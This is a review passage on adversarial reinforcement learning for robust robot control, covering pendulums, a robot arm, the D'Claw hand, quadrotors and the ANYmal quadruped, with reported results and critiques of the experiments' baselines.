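These results suggest that a pendulum controller doesn't need a learned adversary. Engineers with good equations for the machine can calculate the worst disturbance at each state instead of training two networks against each other. However, Lutter and colleagues didn't run a learned adversary on the same machines, so the experiments can't show which approach gives the more robust controller.

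The comparison with domain randomization is also less direct than it looks in the table. The random training varied the machine's parameters, but the worst-case training also disturbed motor commands and states. Lutter and colleagues note that the main modelling errors on the cart-pole were friction and play in the drive, which the randomization left out. On that machine, SAC succeeded less often with randomization (40%) than without it (53.3%). A fairer test would have compared random and calculated worst-case versions of the same four kinds of disturbance.

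The calculation is hard to extend to more complicated robots. A cart-pole's state has only four numbers, so samples can cover the possible states reasonably well. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 24 joint angles and speeds, not counting the motion of its body. In a longer paper, *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021), the team acknowledges that covering the whole range of states becomes infeasible for such machines, and that someone has to tune the disturbance bounds by hand.

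Learning only from visited states would avoid the coverage problem, but the team found that it failed when combined with strong worst-case disturbances. In simulation, training started to fail once the disturbance bounds exceeded about 30% of their full size on the cart-pole and 10% on the Furuta pendulum. The disturbances prevented the controller from learning that it could balance the pendulum. Since motor effort reduces the reward, the controller often learned to do nothing.

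Training from a wide range of states seems to help even without an adversary. In *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021), the team had already found that the version trained without disturbances transferred to hardware better than standard reinforcement learning. Some of the robustness on these pendulums may therefore come from the range of training states rather than from the disturbances.

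### An adversary that chooses the starting position

A learned adversary can also choose the states from which a policy practises. In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*, Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020) trained a seven-jointed KUKA arm to separate an S-shaped object in its gripper from an O-shaped one. The adversary controls the arm for a set number of steps at the start of each episode. The protagonist policy then takes over, with no further interference, and has to move the objects half a metre apart without a collision.

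The adversary's reward at each step is

$$r_A=-V_P(s')$$

where $V_P(s')$ is the protagonist's own estimate of how much reward it will earn from the new state s′. The adversary therefore looks for positions from which the protagonist expects to do badly. Instead of a limit on force, the disturbance bound is the number of steps the adversary may take. It can only produce positions that the arm can reach by moving, which rules out a good many impossible starts.

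Each policy trained in simulation for 10,000 episodes. The simulator reset the arm to one of four entangled positions, and the adversary then moved it elsewhere. The baseline used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, SAC, but always started from one of the four reset positions. Laux and colleagues kept back four slightly different entanglements for testing.

On the physical arm, they tested five policies of each kind, with three attempts from each starting position:

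| Training method | Familiar starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 80% | 10% |
| SAC with adversary | 90% | 41.7% |

The simulated results on the new starts were similar, at 17% without the adversary and 39.7% with it, so the benefit seems to have carried over to hardware.

The fourfold improvement is less certain than the 60 hardware trials behind each figure for new starts might suggest, because the certainty depends mostly on the number of separately trained policies, and there were only five per method. These policies varied so much that the gap of about 32 percentage points is only 1.7 times its standard error. Laux and colleagues also chose the version for the hardware test by comparing nine settings on the same four starts in simulation. This could slightly inflate the result, although all nine settings did better than the baseline in that comparison.

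The experiment has no random baseline on the arm, even in simulation. The winning adversary made just one move before handing over control, and a random nudge of the joints might have given the policy much the same practice. Laux and colleagues mention random shaking as an alternative, but argue that it would need knowledge of the task and wouldn't target the policy's weaknesses.

They did test a random adversary in a simulated maze, where a point had to reach a goal from any location. Success was about 27% with ordinary training, 28% with a random adversary and between 51% and 59% with a learned one. The random adversary rarely got far from the reset point, whereas the learned one reached distant parts of the maze. This result supports using a learned adversary when the hard states are many steps away, but it is much weaker evidence for using one on an arm that needs only a single nudge.

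### Attacking a robot claw through its joints

*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* also ran the trained adversary on the physical robot. The robot was D'Claw, a claw that had to turn a three-armed object through 180° within 40 time steps. The paper's experiment with two arms competing for a block took place only in simulation.

The adversary added its own commands to those of the protagonist:

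$$a=\hat a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

Here $\hat a$ is the protagonist's command to the joints and $\bar a$ is the adversary's, both between −1 and 1 for each joint. The amplitude α bounds the disturbance, so an α of 0.5 lets the adversary change a joint's command by up to half the largest command the protagonist can give. The researchers trained both players in simulation for 20,000 episodes each, with α set to 0.6, and transferred them to the real claw without further training. The baseline was a SAC policy trained for 20,000 episodes without disturbances.

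The paper reports these success rates, with 50 attempts per setting:

| Policy | Disturbance | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Random | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Ordinary SAC | Random | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | Learned adversary | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Ordinary SAC | Learned adversary | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The paper cites these figures in its account of the physical experiment, but it is unclear from the table's title whether the attempts were real or simulated. The demonstration at an amplitude of 0.8 was definitely run on hardware, and its results fit the same pattern. Under random noise, the adversarially trained claw completed the turn easily, while the ordinary one got to about 150° in the attempt shown. Under the learned attack, the adversarially trained claw turned the object about 120°, and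 the ordinary one hardly moved it.

If the table does describe the real claw, the contrast at an amplitude of 0.5 (43 successes out of 50 against 1 out of 50) is the most striking hardware result among these early experiments. It also shows how misleading random tests can be. The ordinary policy succeeded 88% of the time under random noise, which gave little sign that a different disturbance of the same maximum size could stop it almost completely.

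The protection didn't extend far past the training bound. Success against the learned adversary fell from 86% to 4% as the amplitude rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The 86% may itself overstate the protagonist's robustness, because it faced only the adversary it had trained alongside. The researchers also didn't train a policy with random joint noise. Such a policy would probably have coped better with random noise than ordinary SAC did, and it might have resisted the learned attack too.

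### Random networks as adversaries

A random network adversary falls between random noise and a learned adversary. It is a neural network with random weights that disturbs the policy's actions during training. It never learns, so it can't search for the policy's weaknesses. OpenAI used this technique to train the hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), and so did Handa, Allshire and colleagues at NVIDIA in *DeXtreme* (2022).

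Noise that changes independently at every step tends to average out. A random network with fixed weights, however, gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so if it bends a finger too far in a certain pose, it will do so each time the hand returns to that pose. A badly modelled joint would cause similar errors, and the random network can imitate them without the added computation and instability of training an adversary.

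OpenAI's Shadow Dexterous Hand solved a Rubik's cube, and Handa and colleagues' Allegro Hand handled objects with a policy trained entirely in simulation, but neither result shows how much the random network contributed. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* mainly compares automatic with manually chosen domain randomization. *DeXtreme* combined training across a wide range of simulated conditions with a vision system that tracked the object, so the physical hand's performance reflects the whole combination.

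A direct test would train otherwise identical policies with independent noise, a random network or a learned adversary, then run them all on the same hand. D'Claw would suit this test because the amplitude α could cap all the disturbances at the same size.

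## A quadrotor trained against an adversary and flown

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four propellers that steers by spinning some of them faster than others. Like an upright pendulum, it tips over quickly if its controller stops making corrections. Such machines are hard to train against a learned adversary because an adversary that is too strong can stop the controller from learning, as overly strong worst-case disturbances did with Lutter and colleagues' pendulum controllers. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to restrain the adversary, then flew a quadrotor using a policy trained this way.

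### Why a stronger adversary can spoil training

Knocking over an unstable machine is much easier than balancing it, so the adversary tends to learn faster than the policy it attacks. Zhai and colleagues warn that an adversary that wins every time can leave the policy less robust than a weaker adversary would.

The usual remedy is to weaken the adversary by hand, for example by capping its force (as Gu and colleagues did with their pendulum) or letting it act less often. But a force cap doesn't account for the quadrotor's state, and a push that hardly affects a level quadrotor may crash one that is already tilting. Zhai and colleagues instead tried to limit how much a disturbance could destabilise the quadrotor relative to the disturbance's size.

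### The dissipation inequality

Their constraint comes from H-infinity control, the theory behind RARL, which aims to keep a machine's errors small relative to the disturbances that cause them. Zhai and colleagues write this requirement, a bound on what control theorists call the L2 gain, as

$$\frac{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\|r_t\|}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\|\omega_t\|}\le\lambda^2$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the disturbance at step t, $r_t$ is the output signal the controller should protect, the double bars denote size, and λ is a constant.

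Nobody can check this ratio for every possible disturbance, so the method uses a condition on single steps. The condition needs a Lyapunov function F(s), a number that is never negative and behaves like the energy stored in a disturbed system. For a ball rolling in a bowl, F could be the ball's height energy plus its energy of motion. The dissipation inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')]-F(s)\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(\lambda^2\|\omega\|-\|r\|\right)$$

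where s′ is the state that follows s, and both sides are averages over the states that the policy visits. In words, the stored energy can grow only by what the disturbance supplies, minus what the system gives off as output.

Adding up the inequality over an episode shows why it limits the gain. On the left, every intermediate value of F cancels, which leaves the final value minus the starting value. Since the final value can't be negative,

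$$\sum_t\|r_t\|\;\le\;\lambda^2\sum_t\|\omega_t\|+2F(s_0)$$

on average. The total output can't exceed λ² times the total disturbance, plus an allowance for the energy present at the start.

During training, Zhai and colleagues turn the inequality into a penalty:

$$\Delta L=F(s')-F(s)+\tfrac12\left(\|r\|-\lambda^2\|\omega\|\right)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ² is 4, the disturbance has size 0.5 and the output has size 1. F may then rise by at most ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If it rises by 0.8, ΔL is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

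The protagonist maximises its usual objective minus αΔL, where α sets the weight of the penalty. The adversary maximises the opposite objective, also minus αΔL. The penalty discourages both players from causing instability, so the training is no longer strictly zero-sum. The adversary can still push hard, but it incurs a penalty if a push raises F by more than the size of the push allows.

A third neural network learns F. The protagonist and the adversary take turns learning, as in RARL, and the F network learns only during the protagonist's turn.

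The theory guarantees less than the equations might suggest. In H-infinity control, the output is normally an error, which should be small, but Zhai and colleagues use the reward, which the protagonist tries to make large. The theorem also requires F never to be negative, but they train the F network to predict the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected and is negative when the action turned out worse. Finally, a penalty discourages violations of the inequality but does not rule them out. It is safer to treat the constraint as a training aid and judge it by the experiments.

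### Simulated results: changed masses and noisy motors

The most thorough tests used four simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. After training with fixed masses, the experimenters multiplied the masses of two body parts by ten values each, from 0.1 to 1.9, which made 100 combinations. They counted the combinations in which a policy failed less than 2% of the time, and averaged over seven training runs:

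| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Adversary on motor commands | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Domain randomization | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| RARL with the dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

Domain randomization is a demanding comparison because its policy was trained on the same range of masses as the test used. The constrained method still did better on three of the four bodies, although its adversary only applied forces. This supports the idea that training against forces can prepare a policy for errors in mass. Training against an adversary that disturbed motor commands did worse than ordinary training on three bodies, so the choice of what to disturb clearly mattered.

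The experimenters then raised the limit on the adversary's force. On the two pendulums, plain RARL deteriorated quickly once the adversary passed a certain strength, while the constrained version tolerated stronger adversaries. The half-cheetah, which is hard to knock over, showed no significant effect, and results on the hopper fluctuated with both methods. The constraint therefore seems most useful for unstable machines, which is encouraging for its use on a quadrotor.

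Zhai and colleagues trained controllers in GymFC, a flight simulator, to rotate a quadrotor at commanded speeds around three axes: pitch (nose up or down), roll (tilting sideways) and yaw (turning left or right). They added 10% random noise to the motor signals and compared their method with ordinary PPO and with the method whose adversary acts on motor commands.

The constrained policy overshot the commanded speed least on pitch and roll, and it used smaller control signals than the other two, which would reduce motor wear. All three oscillated badly on yaw. The comparison includes a policy trained without an adversary, but the results were judged by eye from response curves. It has no baseline trained with random disturbances. It also leaves out plain RARL, so it can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the adversary.

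### Three payloads and two racing gates

The real aircraft was a quadrotor with a Pixhawk flight controller and a QAV250 frame, a common design for small racing drones. The trained network replaced the controller for rotation speed and was not trained further on the aircraft.

The quadrotor flew over two racing gates in three tests, one with no payload, one with 63.3 grams and one with 98.68 grams. Zhai and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra gram adds 10 to 100 milliwatts to the power a small drone uses to hover, so the heaviest load would have added roughly 1 to 10 watts. They report that the aircraft crossed both gates smoothly and quickly in every test, and they show the three flight paths.

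They also measured how closely the aircraft followed its commanded rotation speeds, and compared the network with a PID controller. PID is the standard hand-tuned feedback controller on drones. It calculates a correction from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. The normalised average errors were:

| Controller | Pitch | Roll | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
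| PID | 0.3595 | 0.3168 | 0.0514 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.2206 | 0.1158 | 0.0721 |

The network's error was 39% lower on pitch and 63% lower on roll, but 40% higher on yaw. These figures are useful because many hardware demonstrations report no error at all. However, neither the table nor its discussion gives the number of flights or separates the results by payload. The researchers used a t-test to mark significant differences, but if it treated successive readings from one flight as independent samples, it would have made the differences seem more certain than they were.

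The two controllers also followed different commands. Zhai and colleagues note that the network mostly tracked faster rotations than the PID controller, which they take as a sign of quicker response. Faster commands are harder to follow, so the comparison could understate the network's advantage. But if the normalisation divides each error by the size of the command, faster commands would make the network's errors look smaller.

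The payloads may have been a fairly mild disturbance for this controller. A weight at the aircraft's centre mainly increases the thrust needed to stay up and has little effect on how the aircraft rotates. A weight on one arm, or a sharp knock to an arm, would test rotation control more directly.

### Beating PID doesn't require an adversary

Zhai and colleagues had an ordinary PPO controller for the same simulated quadrotor, but in the reported flights they compared their policy only with a PID controller. The flights show that a policy trained in simulation against a restrained adversary can control a real quadrotor, but not that the adversary helped, because the policy and the PID controller also differ in almost everything else. Better PID settings, for instance, might have narrowed the gap.

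A network trained without an adversary might have beaten PID too. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) report that their earlier network, trained without disturbances, followed its path better than PID in normal flight. That network controlled the aircraft at a higher level, setting target rotation speeds for another controller to follow, so the two cases aren't identical. But the result makes beating PID weak evidence for adversarial training.

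The flights lacked a baseline, which the PPO controller could have provided if flown over the same gates with the same payloads and commands. Flying a controller trained with plain RARL as well would have shown what the dissipation constraint added.

### Two quadcopter studies without a flown comparison

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control*, Deshpande, Minai and Kumar (2021) trained a simulated 1.5-kilogram quadcopter to reach a fixed point and hover there, but they did not fly a real one. At each training step, the adversary's motor commands had a 10% chance of replacing the policy's. The study had the right baseline, which used the same algorithm and settings without the adversary.

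They then tested both kinds of policy with 11 masses, from half to double the original, and 11 levels of random interference with the motor commands. With 10 simulated attempts for each combination, that made 1,210. The adversarially trained policy generally earned more reward, even with the original mass and no interference. This suggests that the adversary may have improved learning in general, perhaps by making the quadcopter visit a wider range of states. Like the D'Claw experiment, the study had no baseline trained with random interference.

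The researchers describe the motor interference as a stand-in for wind and the changed mass as one for errors in measuring the aircraft. Both are reasonable approximations, but the study provides no evidence about real wind or a real aircraft.

The other study included real flights but no learned adversary. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor*, a student project at Lund University, Javeed and López Jiménez (2023) trained a policy to hover a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone. In one version of the training, a scripted force pushed the simulated drone, changing direction at random every few iterations. The students concluded that training with these pushes had no significant effect on robustness. Under sideways pushes, the policy trained without disturbances earned more reward, and under vertical pushes the two policies earned about the same.

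That comparison appears to have taken place entirely in simulation. On the real Crazyflie, the students flew only the final model and created wind by hand. They report that the drone stabilised fairly well and returned to its hovering point, but they give no error measurements. The flight therefore doesn't confirm that training with disturbances is useless.

There are also reasons to doubt that the simulated result applies more widely. The policy only chose movements of up to 5 centimetres along each axis, and a PID controller carried them out. This controller was the same in both cases and probably provided much of the resistance to wind. The score was also a strange measure of robustness, because it improved as the sideways wind grew stronger. The students attribute this to the wind tilting the drone and carrying it to the target faster.

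They ran into the problem that motivated Zhai and colleagues, even though their disturbances were scripted rather than learned. Training failed when the disturbances were too large.

### Learned adversaries since 2022

A search found no flight tests from 2025 or 2026 of a policy trained against a learned disturbance adversary. Research on such adversaries for aircraft has continued in simulation.

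Hsu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *REFORMA*, provide the best comparison. They trained every policy with domain randomization of the drone's mass, arm length, drag and other properties, so the results show what an adversary adds to it. Some policies faced one adversary and others a group, with training focused on whichever members of the group were doing the most damage. REFORMA also varied the adversaries' strength and trained a network to infer the current conditions from recent flight data. The scores for hovering, where higher is better, were:

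| Training method | No disturbance | Noise | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization only | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| With one adversary | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| With a group of adversaries | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| REFORMA | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Training against adversaries helped most against learned attacks, much as in the D'Claw experiment. Against noise, the differences were small compared with the variation in the scores. The learned attack was surprisingly effective for something that made up only 0.5% to 1.5% of the blended command. A real drone might be that fragile, or the simulator might exaggerate the effect. Finding out would require flying a real drone with the attack running.

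Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, restrain the adversary more simply, by subtracting η²‖w‖² from its reward at each step, where w is the disturbance and η is a coefficient that the algorithm adjusts during training. A stronger disturbance then benefits the adversary only if the extra damage outweighs the extra penalty. They describe their quadrotor tests as numerical simulations. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies RARL to small aeroplanes, and its tests also appear to be simulated. Outside aviation, researchers have used an H-infinity constraint to train a real four-legged robot against a learned pushing force.

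Learned opponents have also flown in pursuit-evasion games. For *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), researchers at KTH in Stockholm trained one drone to chase another and tested the policies in 42 flights with two real Crazyflies. *AgilePE* (2026) also moved a learned pursuer and evader from simulation to real drones. These opponents try to outmanoeuvre the protagonist, but don't push it or corrupt its sensors. The flights therefore tested tactics against another aircraft rather than resistance to wind or modelling errors.

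Simple random gusts may be good enough for training policies for some flying tasks. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, compared policies trained in five kinds of wind, from still air to detailed simulations of the atmosphere. For a hovering racing quadrotor, the policies performed similarly, though the one trained with random gusts did best in every test. Huang attributes the limit on robustness to the motors' maximum force. If that is right, training with a more cleverly chosen wind can't help much once the motors are at full power. However, Huang didn't test a learned adversary, which could also disturb things other than the wind.

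### Estimating the disturbance in flight

An alternative to adversarial training is to measure what is disturbing the aircraft and correct for it. Saj and colleagues first trained a policy in a simulator that gave it the exact force and torque acting on the drone. A real Crazyflie can't sense these directly, so they then trained a second network to estimate them from recent movement and motor signals. Data from three short flights were enough to correct the estimates for the real aircraft.

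They tested this on a 31.5-gram Crazyflie carrying weights at its centre, alongside two policies that received no estimates. The figures are typical position errors in centimetres while the drone tried to hover in place:

| Training method | No payload | 7.5% extra mass | 15% extra mass | 25% extra mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 7.4 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Random forces and torques | 11.1 | not flown | not flown | not flown |
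| Disturbance estimated in flight | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

With the policy trained on random disturbances, the drone shook so badly without a payload that the researchers considered it unsafe to add one. The random forces reached 0.1 newtons along each axis, about a third of the drone's weight. Saj and colleagues think the policy learned to act as if large disturbances were always present and so overreacted to sensor noise. The estimating policy trained with the same kind of disturbances but flew smoothly, so the other policy's lack of information about them was probably a large part of the problem.

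A learned adversary could make this overreaction worse, since it would apply the largest disturbances more often than random sampling does. It might also avoid the problem if something like the dissipation constraint kept training manageable. Nobody in these studies compared the two approaches in flight. The tables give a single error for each condition, with no spread between flights, so the small differences mean little. The gap between 3 and 16 centimetres at the heaviest load is much harder to attribute to chance.

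## A quadruped attacked, retrained and attacked again

Zhai and colleagues flew their quadrotor without its adversary, but Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran their adversary on a real four-legged robot. They then retrained the robot's walking policy in simulation, trained a new adversary against the retrained policy, and attacked the robot again.

The robot was an ANYmal, and its policy was a hard target because it rarely failed in the real world. Takahiro Miki and colleagues had developed the policy for places such as caves and snowy mountains, and the CERBERUS team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition for robots in underground sites. At each step, the policy receives 341 numbers, including the commanded speed, the robot's estimated tilt, recent joint movements and 208 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground.

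Shi and colleagues also attacked a much simpler policy, which receives 48 numbers describing the present moment and no information about the terrain. They used it for many of the simulated experiments and Miki's policy for the hardware tests.

### Three small disturbances

The adversary for Miki's policy could interfere in three ways:

| What it changed | Limit | What this imitates |
|---|---|---|
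| Velocity command | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, and 0.5 rad/s turning | Hazardous commands from an operator or navigation software |
| Orientation reading | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw | Errors in the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons | Stumbling and slipping |

The adversary received the same inputs as the policy and updated its disturbances every 0.02 seconds. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per update, so it took 0.2 seconds to reach full strength.

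These limits are low. Fifteen newtons is about the weight of 1.5 kilograms, or 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. The 3° limit matches errors that occur in ordinary walking. When Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's orientation estimate with motion capture on a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3°. They did not alter the joint-angle readings because modern joint sensors are very accurate.

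### Rewarding falls instead of bad walking

At each step, the adversary's reward is

$$r_A=-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+c_{\text{orient}}\,g_z+c_{\text{shake}}(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+c_{\text{torque}}\sum_j\max\!\left(0,\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1\right)$$

The first term subtracts 1 point from the adversary's reward for every step in which the robot has not failed. The other terms reward the adversary for progress towards a fall. When the robot is upright, $g_z$ is −1, and it increases as the body tips over. The body's roll and pitch speeds are $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$. The last term is positive only when the torque $\tau_j$ in some joint exceeds its soft limit $\tau_{\lim,j}$.

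In one set of experiments, the weights for causing falls were 0.1 for orientation, 0.05 for shaking and 5 for torque. With these weights, the adversary loses about 1.1 points per time step while the robot walks steadily. Ignoring the discount factor, it would lose 55 points over one second of steady walking and 110 over two, so it does best by making the robot fall quickly.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the adversary needed this special reward by removing parts of it, and by replacing it with the negative of the robot's own walking reward, as in zero-sum training:

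| Adversary's reward | Training iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Zero-sum | 320 | No |
| No penalty while the robot stays up | 280 | No |
| No orientation or shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

The zero-sum adversary made the robot follow its commanded speed poorly and strain its joints, but didn't topple it. Shi and colleagues explain that a fall gives a reward of 0, while bad walking brings penalties. Suppose stumbling loses the robot 0.2 points per step. A zero-sum adversary then gains 0.2 points for each step the robot stumbles and nothing after a fall, so it does better by keeping the robot on its feet. The same problem probably explains the failure in the third row. Without a penalty for each step the robot survives, the adversary can keep collecting rewards for shaking the robot and overloading its joints.

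This argument depends on the robot's reward. If ordinary walking brings positive rewards, a fall ends them, so a zero-sum adversary should benefit from causing one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated ANYmal with such a reward, calculated as forward speed minus a small penalty for torque. Undisturbed, the robot received roughly 0.9 points per step. The adversary's reward was the exact negative of the robot's, and the robot fell in 4 of 10 episodes on flat ground, 3 of 10 on hills and 3 of 10 among obstacles.

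The falls are only weak evidence for zero-sum rewards, though. Zhang and colleagues gave the attack full access to the walking network, and it used the network's gradients to calculate which way to push each sensor reading. The adversary learned only which readings to concentrate on. A standard gradient attack with no learned adversary caused almost as many falls on the same terrains (4, 2 and 2).

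### Keeping the attack smooth

Unless it is constrained further, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning tends to switch its disturbances between their positive and negative extremes, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control. Such an attack made the robot fall in simulation, but the errors in a real orientation estimate don't swing back and forth so often. A policy trained to withstand the attack might therefore be prepared for disturbances that don't occur on a real robot.

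Shi and colleagues discouraged it by limiting the adversary network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If this factor is small, a slight movement of the robot can cause only a slight change in the attack. The constant itself is hard to calculate, but it has a simple upper bound:

$$L\le\prod_i\|\theta^i\|_\infty$$

Here $\theta^i$ is the matrix of weights in layer i, and the norm $\|\theta^i\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Each layer can magnify a change in its input by at most its norm, and the standard operations between layers don't magnify changes, so the whole network can magnify a change by at most the product of the norms.

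If the three norms were 2, 3 and 1.5, for example, the bound would be their product, 9, and an input change of 0.01 could alter the output by at most 0.09. Halving all three norms would reduce the bound to about 1.1. Training subtracts λ times the bound from the adversary's objective, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoids, reuses this penalty.

### Pushes that random tests and people missed

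In simulation, Shi and colleagues told the simple policy to walk across flat ground at 0.4 metres per second and pushed the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They tried four kinds of push modelled on standard tests:

- a constant push chosen at random
- a random push that changed every two seconds
- a push at maximum force that changed direction at random every two seconds
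- a random blow lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the random pushes caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary toppled the robot every time. Even if the true failure rate under random pushes were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no falls in 1,000 trials. Random testing would therefore be a very slow way to find this weakness.

The adversary's ability to change its push at every control step doesn't seem to explain its success, because a version limited to five changes per second also worked. Shi and colleagues trained this slower version for a contest against 100 volunteers with a background in robotics. Each volunteer learned the controls and then had five minutes to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks that could push it with up to 100 newtons of force and override its sideways and turning commands.

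Only three volunteers succeeded. In their successful attacks, the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds against the adversary. The volunteers had far less practice than a network trained over many simulated episodes, so the contest doesn't show what a determined expert could do. It still suggests that shoving a robot a few times, a common test, isn't enough to establish that it is robust.

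Shi and colleagues also tested whether training with random pushes would have removed the weakness. They trained a policy like the simple one, but with terrain information and random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times per second. It survived larger attacks than a policy trained without random pushes, but a learned adversary with the same 100-newton limit still toppled it. After further training against an adversary, it withstood stronger attacks, especially on uneven ground. This supports using a learned adversary on top of domain randomization, but some of the improvement may have come from longer training, because Shi and colleagues don't report a comparison policy that had the same extra training with random pushes alone.

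Miki's policy was harder to topple. Adversaries that controlled only the commands, only the orientation readings or only the foot forces failed, while every combination of two or three succeeded. A policy that passes a separate test for each kind of disturbance may therefore still fall when two small problems occur together. In one simulated attack, the adversary also used the terrain, turning the robot at the edge of some stairs before tipping it over. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

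These weaknesses aren't limited to neural networks. Shi and colleagues used the same method in simulation against a conventional controller for another quadruped, the Unitree A1. The adversary also defeated this controller, which plans movements from equations describing the robot.

### The attack on the real ANYmal

The attack on the real robot used only two of the three disturbances: errors in the orientation readings and changes to the velocity commands. An adversary can make both in software, but applying a precise force to a moving foot would need a physical device. Shi and colleagues therefore trained an adversary without forces and ran the same test in simulation and on the real robot. For safety, they attacked the real robot on flat ground.

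With orientation errors of up to 3°, the simulated robot fell. The real robot lost its balance in much the same way, and the experimenters stopped the run before the robot hit the ground, to avoid damaging it. When they scaled the errors down to a maximum of 2°, the robot stayed up in simulation and in reality.

The 3° result confirms that the weakness is real, which matters for a policy with such a good record. Few hardware demonstrations of adversarial training attempt such a test. Simulation and hardware agreed at both 2° and 3°, which suggests that the simulator predicted reasonably well where the real robot would lose its balance, at least for this attack.

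This result does not establish 2° as a safe limit. Shi and colleagues describe the 2° attack as rescaled, and a sequence of errors that works at 3° may not be the best one at 2°. An adversary trained from the start with the smaller limit might have toppled the robot with a different sequence.

The attack also shows little about how often the robot would fall in normal use. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible" because the robot's orientation errors already reach almost 3° indoors and tend to be larger on slippery or uneven ground. But the robot fell when the errors came in a particular sequence, together with hazardous commands. Ordinary errors of the same size would have to follow a similar pattern, and nobody measured how likely that is.

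### Retraining with a 5% dose

Shi and colleagues next trained an adversary with all three kinds of disturbance and used it to improve Miki's policy. They continued training the existing network with the same walking reward. In simulation, each robot had a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low to avoid making the policy too cautious.

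Each player trains fully against a frozen opponent, instead of taking many short turns as in RARL, so the method is easy to apply to a finished policy. But one round may fix only the weakness that one adversary happened to find.

In a simulated experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained the simple policy with random pushes that came mostly from the front and back. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining made the policy more resistant to leftward pushes, but a second adversary then toppled the robot by pushing it to the right. After a second round of retraining, the policy resisted pushes to both sides much better.

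The important test of the retrained Miki policy is therefore a new adversary trained specifically against it. Neither the D'Claw experiment nor Goel and colleagues' retraining included such a test. Shi and colleagues trained a new adversary, and it couldn't topple the robot. The attack still failed when they raised the orientation limit to 5°, which they considered the largest realistic error. The real robot stayed up during the attack even when an operator also pushed it.

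This is a good before-and-after comparison, since the original policy failed at 3° and the retrained one withstood up to 5° combined with pushes. But Shi and colleagues note that each training run tends to settle on a single strategy and that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. Testing the retrained policy against several new adversaries, trained from different random starts, would have been more convincing. The adversaries also never altered the policy's 208 ground-height measurements, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge are probably vulnerable too.

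The hardware test has no matched baseline either. One could have been a copy of Miki's policy given the same amount of extra training, but with random commands, orientation errors and foot forces of the same maximum size, and then attacked by an adversary trained against it. The simulated experiments with random pushes give some reason to expect this copy would have fallen, but they used a different policy and only one kind of disturbance.

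### What the robustness cost

If retraining had made the policy over-conservative, the robot might have worked its joints harder or followed its commanded speed less accurately. Shi and colleagues report these changes after retraining:

| Terrain | Average joint torque | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.42 N·m | +0.002 m/s |
| Rough | −1.76 N·m | −0.006 m/s |
| Standard stairs | +0.26 N·m | +0.008 m/s |
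| Random stones | −0.26 N·m | +0.006 m/s |

The speed errors changed by less than a centimetre per second, which supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the robot's ability to follow commands did not change significantly. The torques are harder to interpret because the table gives no starting values, so a drop of 1.76 newton-metres could be a large or small share of the original torque. Shi and colleagues don't state whether they measured these changes in simulation or on the real robot, though the terrain names suggest simulation.

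### Wet boards, a mattress and mountain roads

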